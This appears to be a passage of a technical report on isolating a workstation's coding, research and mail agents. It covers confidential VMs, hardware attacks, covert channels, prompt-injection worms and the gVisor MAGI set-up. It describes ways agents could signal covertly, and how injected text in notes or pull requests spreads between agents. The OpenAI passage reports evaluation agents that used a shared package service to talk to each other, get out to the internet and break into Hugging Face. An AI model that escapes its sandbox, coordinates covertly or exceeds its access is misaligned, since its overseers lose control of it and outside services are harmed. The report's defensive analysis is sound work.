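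The host still schedules the virtual machine and can stop it at any time. Flaws in the guest's software are as exploitable as before. Asad and colleagues exclude invasive physical attacks and acknowledge that timing and other side channels remain. The owner has to trust AMD's hardware, firmware and keys instead of the host's software.

To prevent rollback, AMD ties the key that signs the reports to the chip's firmware version. Each chip repeatedly hashes a secret seed. In simplified form, firmware version 10 receives the result after 245 rounds and version 12 after 243. Version 12 can calculate version 10's value by hashing twice more, but version 10 can't reverse the hash to get version 12's. An attacker who takes over old firmware therefore shouldn't be able to sign as newer firmware.

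### Airlock: the agent and its supervisor in separate confidential VMs

A single confidential VM containing both an agent and its supervisor would protect them from the host but not from each other. *Airlock*, from researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft, puts each in a separate confidential VM under Arm's CCA. The design assumes that the agent controls its VM's kernel and that the host is also hostile and may be helping the agent.

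One virtual machine holds the agent, its tools and any sub-agents. The other, called the Airlock VM, holds OpenShell's supervisor and management components and the real credentials, and controls the network card and the disk. In place of those two devices, the agent's virtual machine has only a virtual socket and a virtual file system that the Airlock VM serves through memory the two share.

Trusted firmware below both virtual machines protects this connection. Each virtual machine has a policy that identifies the other by a hash of its initial state. The firmware activates the shared memory only if the two policies agree and the hashes match. After that, it prevents the agent's virtual machine from sharing memory with the host, and neither the agent nor the host can change the policies. The Airlock VM's attestation report covers its own software, the identity of the agent's virtual machine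 and these restrictions.

A new encrypted web connection takes the following path:

1. OpenShell's process in the agent's virtual machine catches the request and passes it to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor treats the request as hostile and checks the destination and the type of web request against the owner's policy.
3. The Airlock VM records the connection in an external audit log and waits for a signed receipt.
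4. It opens the connection through its own network card, replaces any placeholder with the real credential and relays the data.

The agent's whole file system belongs to the Airlock VM, which checks each request against rules for reading and writing particular paths. Some rules apply only to certain users, and the Airlock VM gets the requesting user's ID from the agent's kernel. An agent that controlled that kernel could presumably pose as any user in its virtual machine and get the access the rules give that user, but nothing beyond that.

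The audit log uses Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or deletes old ones. Each record includes the hash of the previous record, so removing or altering one breaks the chain. The Airlock VM sends file records in batches every two seconds without delaying the agent. When nothing happens, it sends a heartbeat message every ten seconds. An attacker who took over the Airlock VM could suppress the last few seconds of file records and write false ones from then on, but couldn't change earlier entries. The log holds details of each connection, such as its destination, but not the data the agent sent.

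### What Airlock's tests measured

The researchers had no access to a commercial processor with CCA, so they tested the functions in an emulator and measured speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a small development board without CCA, using software to imitate the missing hardware. They call the results a "best-effort approximation". Except for the signalling test, the comparison figures come from a single confidential VM that held everything.

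| Measurement | Comparison | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and reply between two confidential VMs | 38.5 µs through the host | 9.9 µs through the firmware |
| 64-byte message and reply | 35.3 µs | 30.9 µs |
| 256 KB message and reply | 171.8 µs | 374.5 µs |
| Socket throughput | – | 51 to 70% lower |
| Writes saved to disk one at a time | – | 35% lower throughput |
| Average agent task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s, or 95.0 s with the audit log |

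Other file operations slowed by at most 14%. The effect on whole tasks was small because the agent spent over 70% of its time waiting for the model. The audit log added 259 ms to each new encrypted connection, and a task opened about 15. These averages come from 12 tasks, each run six times, and the agent didn't take the same number of steps every time. Tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4% faster with Airlock, probably by chance.

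The tests measured speed and basic function, and no agent tried to break out in them. The argument for Airlock's security rests on an analysis of its design. The Airlock VM contains a full Linux kernel, which by default directly processes socket messages that the agent's virtual machine writes. A flaw in the code that handles these messages could give the agent control of the supervisor, its credentials and the network card.

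Airlock's threat model excludes:

- physical attacks and flaws in the processor or its firmware,
- denial of service,
- wrong or harmful content in what the agent produces,
- misuse of remote services that the policy permits.

The design reduces covert channels without eliminating them. It also doesn't stop the host from restoring an old copy of the disk, which would bring back deleted notes or an outdated policy. The researchers tested an additional file system that detects this, but on their board it slowed large reads from 112 to 14 MB/s. The board has no encryption hardware, so they expect a much smaller slowdown on production processors.

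Airlock would need two confidential VMs for each agent, or six for the workstation's three agents. The test agent called a model over the internet, but the workstation's model server would run on the same machine, outside the agents' VMs. Unless that server also ran in a confidential VM, with a GPU that supports confidential computing, a hostile host could read every prompt, including any mail the mail agent sent to the model. Airlock would still give that agent's credentials more protection from the host.

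### Attacks on confidential-computing hardware

Several recent attacks undermine the hardware guarantees that designs like Airlock depend on. The worst are those that let an attacker forge attestation reports, because a verifier that trusts a forged report sends its secrets to an unprotected machine.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) shows that an attacker who controls the host's software and firmware can extract the secret seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first with SEV-SNP, without special equipment. With the seed, the attacker can sign a report for any firmware version, so requiring the newest version no longer helps. A verifier that doesn't trust the host should refuse reports from Milan processors.

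*Fabricked*, an attack from ETH Zurich, lets a malicious host forge attestation reports and also read and change the memory of an SEV-SNP virtual machine. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers disclosed it in April 2026 and say it needs only software and works every time.

Other attacks change what a virtual machine does. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues) showed that a host can alter a guest's stack pointer, which tells a program where its current working data is. According to The Hacker News (2026), AMD released fixes in July and October 2025, and Zhang recommends temporarily turning off hyperthreading for sensitive virtual machines. Google found another flaw that let an attacker load malicious microcode, the processor's internal program. AMD says that after its update, a virtual machine can check through attestation that the fix is present.

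Physical attacks are harder to fix. TEE.fail and Battering RAM, both from 2025, extract secrets through a small device placed between the memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, and that only a change to the hardware can correct this. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix for TEE.fail. According to The Hacker News (2026), DDRop, a hardware attack published in September 2026, silently discards data on its way to memory and affects both makers' processors. Such attacks are harder in a guarded data centre than in an office, but the workstation's threat model excludes physical access to the hardware.

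A host can also learn about a virtual machine without breaking its encryption. TDXRay traces which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine uses. AMD's *TDXRay* treats leaks of this kind as outside SEV-SNP's threat model, and AMD advises programmers to write code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets.

Fixes often take months to arrive, because AMD gives many of them to server makers, who then have to release their own updates. For Skyfall, another attack on SEV-SNP, AMD dated its microcode 12 August but planned to deliver the platform firmware in November. A verifier should therefore set a minimum firmware version and raise it when fixes arrive, even if some machines then fail the check until their makers release the update. Researchers haven't published a comparable list of attacks on Arm's CCA, but they have had hardly any processors to test, so this is weak evidence that CCA is secure.

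## How can separated agents still affect one another?

Attestation can confirm that the workstation started with the right kernel, broker and proxies. But even when these work as designed, the three agents still share a disk, a processor and a model server, and some read text that another has written. Each of these can carry information or influence between agents.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, named the problem of letting a borrowed program use private data without leaking it. On the workstation, that program might be a hostile package the coding agent installed.

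Lampson lists ways such a program could leak data. It could store the data until its author next ran it, write them to a file, send them in a message or encode them in the bill for its services. It could also open and close a file so that another program found it sometimes busy and sometimes free, or slow down the computer in a pattern that another program could measure.

The strictest remedy, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson rejects this as impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak data. It would also prevent an agent from calling its model. The paper's more useful transitivity rule lets a confined program call another program only if that program is trusted or also confined. For the coding agent, this rule applies to the model server, the package mirror and every tool server.

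Later researchers sorted these leaks into three kinds of channel:

- A direct channel uses something that is meant to carry data, such as a file, a socket or a chat message. Ordinary access rules control it.
- A storage channel uses a stored value that isn't meant for messages, such as the amount of free disk space. One program changes the value and another reads it.
- A timing channel uses delays. One program changes how long an operation takes, and another measures the time.

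Storage and timing channels are both covert channels, which need a cooperating sender and receiver. For example, suppose a hostile package in the coding agent's sandbox has the source code but no open internet connection. It could send the code over a covert channel to a second hostile program in the research agent's sandbox, which has a connection. In a side channel, by contrast, the victim leaks information unintentionally, so an attacker needs only a receiver.

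### A matrix for the workstation

Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) gives a systematic way to look for covert channels. The analyst makes a table with a row for each observable property of each shared resource and a column for each system operation. A cell gets an R if the operation reveals something about the property and an M if it modifies the property. Any row with both letters may be a channel. In a small example from UT Austin's *Detecting Covert Channels*, deleting a file modifies whether it exists and reading it reveals whether it exists, so the row for the file's existence has both letters.

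The same table works with agents in the columns. Suppose the workstation's owner has added a package cache that the coding and research agents share, and a chat room where all three agents post their progress.

| Resource | What agents can change or observe | Coding agent | Mail agent | Research agent | Possible channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding workspace | File contents | R, M | – | – | None between agents |
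| Package cache | Which packages it already holds | R, M | – | R, M | Storage |
| Chat room | Messages | R, M | R, M | R, M | Direct |
| Model queue | How long a request waits | R, M | R, M | R, M | Timing |
| Disk space | Free space on the shared disk | R, M | R, M | R, M | Storage |
| Processor load | How long a fixed calculation takes | R, M | R, M | R, M | Timing |

The package cache gives two agents a path in each direction, and each of the last four rows gives three agents six paths. That makes 26 possible paths, of which the owner intended only the six in the chat room.

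Some of these paths may not work in practice. According to Kemmerer, a storage channel requires that both programs can access the same value, the sender can change it, the receiver can detect the change, and the two have some way to start the exchange and stay synchronized. Free disk space can meet all four conditions, since the sender can create a large scratch file to signal a one and leave the space free to signal a zero. A timing channel also requires that both programs have a clock.

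The matrix must also include indirect paths. The mailbox is missing from the table because only the mail agent can read it. But if the mail agent posts summaries in the chat room, the other two agents learn something about the mailbox from them, so both get an R in the mailbox row. Kemmerer repeats this step until no new entries appear. On the workstation, this reveals a path from the mailbox through the chat room to the research agent, whose web requests leave the machine.

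Kemmerer says the method increases confidence that the list of channels is complete but can't guarantee it. UT Austin's notes limit the method to storage channels, although Kemmerer's paper also gives conditions for timing channels. Timing channels are harder to list because programs share many small parts of the processor that aren't in the operating system's documentation.

### How much a slow channel can carry

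A channel that carries one bit per second can leak a 256-bit key in just over four minutes, but it would take about ten years to leak the coding agent's 40 MB compressed repository.

| Data | At 0.1 bit/s | At 1 bit/s | At 100 bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit login code (20 bits) | 200 seconds | 20 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 256-bit key | 43 minutes | 256 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Email of 3 kB | 2.8 days | 6.7 hours | 4 minutes |
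| Repository of 40 MB | 101 years | 10 years | 37 days |

The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) explains the US Defense Department's criteria for secure systems. Under those criteria, a covert channel below 0.1 bit per second is acceptable, and designers should reduce faster ones to 1 bit per second where they can. The guide describes channels above 100 bits per second as inappropriate in a secure system.

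According to the guide, one limit may not suit every system. The guide gives the example of a computer that processes 10,000 satellite images and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second. Leaking one image takes about 200 seconds, so an hour's leak exposes less than 0.2% of the data, which the guide describes as negligible. But on a system that generates 64-bit keys for eight-hour sessions, a channel of only 0.1 bit per second leaks a key in under 11 minutes. The guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second for such a system.

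The workstation's owner can't expect to slow every channel to 0.002 bits per second. Keeping small secrets out of the sandboxes is easier. The broker does this by holding the keys and withholding messages that contain login codes, so only bulky data is left for a slow channel to leak.

### Noise, delays and fixed shares

An owner who wants to slow a covert channel can add noise. The National Computer Security Center gives the example of process numbers. If the kernel numbers new processes consecutively, a program can tell from a gap in its own numbers that another program has started a process. This channel can carry 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning the numbers at random reduces it to almost nothing and costs hardly any speed. (Separate process-ID namespaces, which the workstation's containers already have, serve a similar purpose.)

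Elsewhere, adding noise can slow the machine more. The guide cites an analysis in which extra processes that changed shared values at random removed up to about 75% of a typical channel's capacity but also slowed the machine. After a 75% reduction, a channel that carried 1 bit per second would still leak a 256-bit key in 17 minutes. Another method, "fuzzy time", gives programs a slightly irregular clock. It slowed one VAX computer by 5 to 6%.

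Delays work best against covert signaling when they apply to operations that are rare in normal use. If the sandbox waits a few seconds before reporting that the disk is full, a program that signals by filling the disk communicates much more slowly, while an honest agent is rarely delayed. The same delay on every file operation would make the machine unusable.

For the model queue, the gateway could hold each finished reply until the next full second. This would add half a second on average and prevent the agents from receiving replies word by word. It would hide small differences in waiting time, but an agent could still detect a five-second delay caused by another agent's long job. The separate salts for each agent's prompt cache don't help here, because the agents still wait in the same queue.

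Partitioning stops agents from sharing a resource. If each agent has a fixed disk quota and sees only its own free space, agents can no longer affect one another through disk space. Processor time can also be divided into fixed turns, but an agent's unused turns must stay empty, because giving them to another agent would reveal that the first was idle. Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 paper that storage channels can be closed with little overhead, while closing the rest imposes an "unreasonable performance penalty", according to Purdue University's summary.

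Lampson had already suggested the less demanding option of accepting some leakage and limiting its rate. The owner can also log suspicious patterns, but the National Computer Security Center warns that the owner often can't tell a covert signal from normal work in the log. A sender can encrypt the data first, so the log won't show what leaked.

### Leaks through the processor

Agents running on separate kernels can still leak data to one another through a shared processor. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work can leave traces in its caches that another program can detect by timing. Since 2018, researchers have found many ways to read secrets through such traces, and a fix for one attack often leaves another possible.

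VUSec, a security research group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, combined two older weaknesses in an attack called L1TF Reloaded. From one virtual machine on Google Cloud, the researchers could learn which other customers were using the same computer and which programs they ran. They also read a web server's encryption key from another virtual machine. In its disclosure report, VUSec concluded that customer data at Google had been "at direct risk".

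On Amazon's cloud, the same researchers could read some non-sensitive information from the host but nothing from other customers' virtual machines, according to Security Boulevard's *A New Security Threat to Public Clouds From Old Vulnerabilities* (2025). Amazon credits its hypervisor's design, which it says does more than patch known flaws. Amazon sponsored some of the research, but the difference between the two clouds suggests that a host is safer when the processor leaks data if it keeps less guest data within reach.

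VMScape, an attack from ETH Zurich, lets a virtual machine read the memory of the QEMU process that runs it on the host. That memory may hold secrets such as a disk-encryption key. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* reports that the attack reads 32 bytes per second, enough to read a 256-bit key in one second once the attacker has found it. VMScape affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's Coffee Lake.

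The fix clears the processor's stored branch predictions after the guest stops running and before QEMU continues. Linux Adictos puts the typical slowdown at about 1%, but Google's *x86/vmscape*, a note on the change to the Linux kernel, says workloads slow down more if they often switch between the guest and a program like QEMU. On the workstation, this would affect the coding agent when a build reads many files that aren't yet in the guest's memory.

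Kaspersky considers a real VMScape attack on modern servers unlikely, partly because confidential VMs encrypt their secrets. The workstation's ordinary microVMs don't have that protection. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers say that systems are safe if they run no untrusted code in virtual machines, but the coding agent's virtual machine is meant to run such code.

Containers are also exposed to attacks on the kernel they share. The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack* describes Interrupt Injection, an attack that MIT researchers published in August 2026. An ordinary program on an AMD Zen 2 machine with all default protections on could read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second, with about 92% accuracy. In five of ten attempts, it found and read the file that holds the system's password hashes. Linux now has a fix.

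Another attack from the same month shows why blurring clocks is an unreliable defence. Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs many customers' programs in shared processes, had restricted precise local clocks. But researchers used a clock outside the service to read a login token from a neighbouring program at up to 12 bits per second with 99.16% accuracy, according to eSecurity Planet's *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker*. Both programs belonged to the researchers, and Cloudflare has since strengthened its isolation. Lipner had noted the same problem in 1975, since users can also tell time from outside the system.

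Installing kernel and processor updates is the easiest defence for the workstation. The owner can also reserve whole processor cores for each agent's virtual machine, so that two agents never use the same core's private caches. This is practical with 16 cores, although the mail agent's cores would be idle most of the day and the agents would still share the larger cache that serves all cores.

### Influence through permitted text and files

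Direct channels are easier for an attacker to use than covert ones because they are fast and already open. Suppose an attacker publishes a malicious package in a permitted registry, along with a web page claiming that a software library needs it. The research agent reads the page and repeats the claim in its notes. The broker copies the notes to the coding agent, as its rules allow, and the coding agent installs the package, which puts the attacker's code in a sandbox that the attacker could not contact directly.

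The reader doesn't have to be another agent. Ordinary programs outside the sandbox also act on files that agents write:

| What an agent writes | What acts on it later | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| A message or summary | Another agent's model | The second agent treats injected text as an instruction |
| A notes file | The same agent's next session, or another agent | The instruction survives a restart |
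| A tool setting | The program that starts the agent's tools | A command runs outside the sandbox |
| A build script | The owner's build program | The agent's code runs under the owner's account |

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* deals mainly with the last three rows. Besides limits on network access, the company's red team considers two controls mandatory. The operating system must block writes outside the agent's workspace, because the home folder contains files that a shell runs automatically and settings that can redirect data to another address. It must also block writes to the agent's own configuration files, even inside the workspace.

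The second rule is necessary because many coding tools read settings from the project folder. These settings can define hooks, which are commands that run at certain events, or commands that start MCP tool servers, and both often run outside the sandbox. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md are also dangerous because the agent loads them in every session. If a malicious setting enters the repository, it can affect everyone who copies the project.

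NVIDIA says the owner should edit such files by hand, and the agent should be unable to change them even with the owner's approval. This is sensible, because people who approve many requests stop reading them. For other exceptions to the sandbox's rules, NVIDIA wants a new approval each time, so that one careless approval doesn't grant permanent access. It also recommends replacing sandboxes regularly, before code and secrets accumulate in them.

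Build scripts are harder to protect because the coding agent may need to change them as part of its job. A rule that blocked changes to every file a program might run would also block changes to the source code, so the owner still has to review changes to these files before the host uses them. NVIDIA excludes wrong or manipulated output from its guidance and treats it as the user's responsibility, so its controls wouldn't stop the research agent's misleading note either.

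### Injected text that spreads

An injected instruction can tell an agent to repeat it in whatever the agent writes next. In 2024, researchers demonstrated such a prompt, which they named Morris II after an early internet worm. The prompt spread between test email assistants by making each one copy it into its replies. No sandbox failed, because the assistants were designed to write replies.

Such text spreads faster when more agents read it at once. In a chain of three agents, each has to accept the instruction and pass it on before the next one sees it, while in a chat room every agent reads it at the same time. If each agent independently has a 10% chance of following an injected instruction, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two readers and 61% with nine.

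This calculation treats the agents as independent, but all three agents on the workstation use the same model, so a text that misleads one is more likely to mislead the others. Different models might fail on different texts, which is a minor reason to give the mail agent a different model.

Labels such as "from the research agent, based on web pages" help the receiving agent's model judge a message, but the model can still ignore them. The broker can impose stricter control by limiting what a message may contain. If the coding agent needs only a library's name, version number and licence, the broker can accept those three fields and reject free text. However, the agents then lose the explanations that made the notes useful, and a hostile page can still supply the name of a malicious package.

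### OpenAI's shared package service

OpenAI learned in July 2026 that a single shared service can undermine separate sandboxes. It was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container with tools such as a shell, Python and a browser. The company controlled network access separately from the containers.

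OpenAI ran an internal package service, JFrog Artifactory, so that the agents could get software packages without direct access to public registries. It gave many of the agents' workloads the same credential for the service. Some workloads could also read web pages through a controlled cache.

The supposedly isolated agents used the package service to communicate with each other and to reach the internet. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. In Kemmerer's matrix, the package service would have had both an R and an M for every agent, although installing packages requires only an R.

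OpenAI had warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an evaluation that was using the package service in unintended ways, but those on call advised that the run didn't have to stop. On 5 July, after heavy use had made the service unavailable, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it and shut it down. Over the next day or so, the company removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and restricted what agents could request.

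Evaluations resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents began to get out through another, previously unknown flaw in the same service. Even with the first flaw fixed, many agents still depended on one complicated program that had more network access than they did.

The agents' tasks help explain their persistence. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), and some may be impossible. Yet 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Agents with more time to work were also more likely to join the discussions. OpenAI believes its models carried over a habit from training, where they had an official tool for working together.

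The company says the models were far less likely to attack infrastructure when preliminary tests used the instructions and software from its commercial products. An ordinary coding agent is therefore less likely to do so than the models in the incident. An owner can reduce the risk further by setting a step limit and accepting "I could not do this" as a valid result.

### OpenAI's planned hardening

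OpenAI's new architecture assumes that an attacker may take over any single workload, service or computer. The changes to networking and access have the most to do with the package service:

- The company is restricting outgoing connections to approved destinations and closing indirect routes through shared services and cloud systems.
- High-risk workloads may not reach the internet either directly or through another service. They may use only a cached copy of web content that a specific task needs.
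- Separate gateways and firewalls enforce these limits, and additional controls are meant to prevent a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network boundary.
- Several independent monitors look for attempts to get around the rules and for unusual amounts of outgoing data.

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in virtual machines. Network controls apply at both the sandbox and the computer cluster, so a mistake in one layer shouldn't open the other. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these virtual machines can still use.

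Under Lampson's transitivity rule, a data centre package service that untrusted agents call has to be either trustworthy or confined, and the incident showed that this one was neither. The plan addresses the right weakness, but the report describes intended effects and gives no test results for the finished system. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to attack the controls regularly, which should give better evidence than a single review.

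### What each remedy costs

Every way of separating agents further also makes it harder for them to help each other. The five main remedies close different paths:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What remains | Cost to cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caches | One agent planting files for another or seeing what it has downloaded | Shared disk space and network load | Each agent repeats the other's downloads and preparation |
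| Read-only mirror | Agents leaving files or messages in the package service | Flaws in the mirror, and signals if requests change what it stores | Agents can't publish a package for each other |
| One-way transfer | Data flowing back from the receiver | Injected text in the permitted direction | The receiver can't ask questions or report mistakes |
| Credentials for each agent | One agent using another's access, and uncertainty about who did what | Exchange through any place that both may write to | Little, apart from more keys to manage |
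| Human review | Changes that a careful reader recognises as harmful | Well-disguised instructions and tired reviewers | Agents wait for a person |

Separate caches are worth the extra downloads and disk space on the workstation. If the coding and research agents both need the same 500 MB of packages, the machine downloads and stores them twice, and the extra 500 MB is trivial on a modern disk. A company with 1,000 agents would need another 500 GB, so it has a better reason to run a mirror.

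A read-only mirror can still carry signals between agents if it fetches packages on request. When one agent requests a rare package, the mirror stores it, and another agent can tell from a faster download that someone has already requested it. The owner can prevent this by filling the mirror from a fixed list each night, but an agent that needs a package outside the list then has to wait until the next day.

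One-way transfer suits the research agent's notes, which the workstation's broker already copies only to the coding agent. To keep the transfer strictly one-way, the broker should queue each file without reporting whether the coding agent has read it, because a series of such reports could carry data back. The research agent then doesn't learn that a file was useless, and the owner has to pass on any follow-up question from the coding agent.

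Giving each agent its own credentials should come first, because it restricts cooperation the least. The owner can then give an agent read access without write access, revoke one agent's key without stopping the others, and trace each request in the log to the agent that made it. But two agents with individual keys can still exchange messages if both keys allow writing to the same folder.

Human review is the only one of the five that considers what a message means, but it is also the slowest. If the agents exchange 30 files a day and each takes two minutes to check, the owner spends an hour a day on review. Even trained staff can see a warning and underestimate it, as happened at OpenAI in June. The company now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

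The owner should therefore review only the few transfers that can cause lasting harm, such as build scripts and attachments from strangers, and use fixed rules for the rest. The chat room isn't worth keeping on this workstation because it gives text from the web and strangers' emails a direct path to the coding agent, and the agents can report their progress to the owner separately.

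## How do the parts fit together on one machine?

In April 2026, the gVisor team put three different agents on one machine and ran each agent, and every service it used, in gVisor sandboxes. *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) lists the commands the team used, so anyone can trace which paths between the agents stayed open.

The machine was a rented Google Cloud server with eight Nvidia L4 GPUs. All three agents shared one Ollama model server and one chat room on a Matrix server, which the team also ran on the machine.

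| Agent | Model | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Gemma 4 26B | Chrome, inside the agent's own sandbox |
| PicoClaw, a minimal agent | GLM-4.7-Flash | Web search, a shell and GitHub |
| Hermes Agent | Qwen3.5 27B | Code execution, a Firefox-based browser and a web crawler, all outside the agent's sandbox |

Two details of Perot and Chen's setup are worth copying. Hermes runs code through a Docker engine, which would normally mean giving it access to the host's engine. Perot and Chen instead started a second engine inside a gVisor sandbox and gave Hermes only that engine's socket, so an agent that misuses it gains control of one sandbox instead of the host. They also had doubts about the browser project's code, so they built its image in a temporary sandbox that they deleted afterwards.

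### Eight intended links, 56 possible ones

Eight containers, including the three agents, the model server and the chat server, shared Docker's default bridge. The commands set up eight links between them, such as the one from Hermes to its browser, but the link option mainly lets one container find another by name. According to Docker's *Bridge network driver*, containers on the same bridge can reach each other without restriction, so each of the eight could reach the other seven, giving 56 directed paths.

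OpenClaw could therefore send commands to Hermes's browser, which accepted requests without a password in the team's test. PicoClaw's start command doesn't publish port 18790, which the post lists, but the other containers could still connect to it. The crawler had a separate network, but all three agents could reach it through the port Docker published on the host.

gVisor's *FAQ* says Docker's built-in name lookup fails under gVisor on networks the owner creates, and suggests the default bridge as one workaround. Fixed IP addresses also work, and they let the owner keep separate networks.

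The set-up published five ports for the chat server, its web page, the model server (Ollama), OpenClaw's control page and the crawler. A cloud firewall may have shielded this server, but on an office workstation, Docker's default for published ports would have let any colleague's computer connect to Ollama. Ollama's local interface requires no authentication and includes a call for deleting models, so one agent could have deleted another's model, even though each had its own.

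Three other settings would be risky to copy:

- The main gVisor runtime allows raw network packets and access to host sockets in every sandbox, although the post explains these settings only by the needs of the code-execution service.
- Only the crawler's containers have memory and processor limits in the published configuration, so a runaway agent could slow down all the others.
- The commands install version 1.19.0 of Nvidia's container toolkit, which has the flaw that Nvidia published in July (CVE-2026-24260).

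### Credentials in the sandboxes and a public screenshot

OpenClaw's password for the chat server is in its configuration file, and PicoClaw's file holds a chat token and a GitHub token. Both agents can read and change these files. PicoClaw also reads pull requests that strangers write, has a shell and can contact any website. An injected instruction in a pull request could make it send its GitHub token to the attacker, and gVisor would not prevent this.

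The agents had unrestricted internet access. When the team asked OpenClaw for a screenshot of a web page, its interface couldn't display the image, so the agent uploaded it to a public image host and replied with the address. This did no harm because the screenshot showed gVisor's home page. With the same access, a mail agent might have uploaded a picture of an invoice for the same reason, even without an attacker.

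Perot and Chen used the set-up to show that gVisor can run all the parts of an agent system. They call it "a contrived example" and say it makes no practical sense. They turned off authentication to simplify the demonstration, and tell readers not to use those settings in real deployments. They also say that gVisor doesn't decide what to sandbox or permit, so an agent needs strong policies as well.

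### A redesign for the workstation

The workstation can keep a separate sandbox for each agent and close the open paths. Each agent gets its own kernel, no network interface and a private folder of sockets. The sockets connect to the host processes described in earlier sections: the gateway to the model server, the egress proxy, the broker's mail or repository process, and the process that copies files.

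These processes hold the rules and the credentials. Perot and Chen want an agent to be able to repair its own code and settings, which means it can change anything inside its sandbox, including a policy. They therefore recommend keeping both the rules and the credentials outside the sandbox. The workstation is stricter and also keeps standing instructions and tool permissions in a read-only image. The disadvantage is that the owner has to build a new image to correct a wrong setting that OpenClaw could otherwise have fixed in seconds.

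The mail agent gets its own server with the 5 GB model, and the other two agents share a server with the 20 GB model. Both servers run in the virtual machine that controls the GPU. The host starts from the verified system image.

Only the broker, the proxy and the gateways can write to the log. The log process also sends each entry to the owner's laptop, because an attacker with root on the workstation could rewrite the local copy.

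The owner also needs a quick way to stop everything. Podala Narasimha recommends a single rehearsed action that disables an agent and revokes its access. On the workstation, one script could kill the agents' control groups, close the proxy and revoke the mail and repository tokens at the services that issued them. Revoking the tokens protects the accounts even if the attacker has copied the tokens from the broker.

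### One agent's configuration

A microVM is the stronger choice for the coding agent, but gVisor makes it easier to compare the redesign with the demonstration. The following sketch starts the coding agent under gVisor:

```
runsc install --runtime=agents -- --host-uds=open

docker run --detach --name=coding --runtime=agents \
  --network=none --read-only --cap-drop=ALL \
  --security-opt=no-new-privileges --user=20001:20001 \
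  --memory=24g --cpuset-cpus=0-7 --pids-limit=2000 \
  --tmpfs=/tmp:size=4g \
  --mount=type=bind,src=/srv/coding,dst=/work \
  --mount=type=bind,src=/run/agents/coding,dst=/run/agent,readonly \
  coding-agent@sha256:<approved hash>
```

The first command creates a runtime that lets sandboxes connect to host sockets but not create them. The second gives the agent one writable project folder, temporary space and its own sockets, but no network access. The research agent would use cores 8–11 and the mail agent would use cores 12–13, each with its own user ID and folders. In a microVM, vsock ports would replace the sockets.

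Some tools need a real network interface. For these, the owner can create one internal Docker network per agent and connect the proxy to both that network and an outside one, as Docker's *Networking overview* describes. This isolates the agent less than having no network. Neergaard and Murray note in Docker's description of internal networks that containers can still reach the host's gateway address and, through it, any host service that listens there.

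### Each path, its control and the risk left

| Path | Control | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to host | A separate kernel for each agent | A flaw in gVisor or the virtual machine monitor, combined with one in the host |
| Agent to another agent's files | Separate folders and user IDs | A folder mounted in the wrong sandbox |
| Agent to another agent's ports | No network interface | Contact through a service that both use |
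| Agent to internet | A proxy with a list for each agent | Permitted sites that accept data from anyone |
| Agent to mailbox or repository | A broker process with a fixed list of actions | A permitted action for the wrong purpose |
| Agent to model | A gateway that accepts only text generation, and a salt for each agent | A server flaw that exposes the coding agent's prompts to the research agent, or the reverse |
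| Research notes to coding agent | One-way copies of small text files | Injected instructions in the notes |
| Coding workspace to the owner's programs | Review before anything on the host runs | A harmful change that the owner overlooks |
| Agent to log | No socket to the log process | Floods of requests that bury the important entries |
| Agent to the next start-up | A verified, read-only system image | Injected text in notes and workspaces |
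| Agent to agent through the processor or disk | Separate cores and disk quotas | Slow covert channels |

Podala Narasimha describes the "Agents Rule of Two", which helps to check such a table as a whole. Meta formalised the rule from an idea that Simon Willison popularised. Serious harm usually requires one session to combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data or privileged actions, and the ability to communicate with the outside or change something there. Removing any one of these greatly limits what an injected instruction can do.

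The research agent reads untrusted pages and contacts websites, but has nothing sensitive. The coding agent runs untrusted packages and holds the source code, so its outside connections must be tightly restricted. The mail agent combines untrusted input, private data and outside contact, because it reads strangers' messages, sees private ones and can reply to approved recipients. If it could only draft replies for the owner to send, it could no longer contact anyone outside unsupervised. For an owner who sends 20 replies a day, the extra clicks would be a minor inconvenience.

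### What a third layer adds

Suppose a leak requires three controls to fail, and each fails in 1% of attacks. If the failures are independent, all three fail in one attack in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that a single fault can disable all three at once, with a probability of 0.1%. The total becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001001,

or about one in a thousand.

| Number of controls | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 0.1% shared fault |
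|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.099% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.110% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.1000% |

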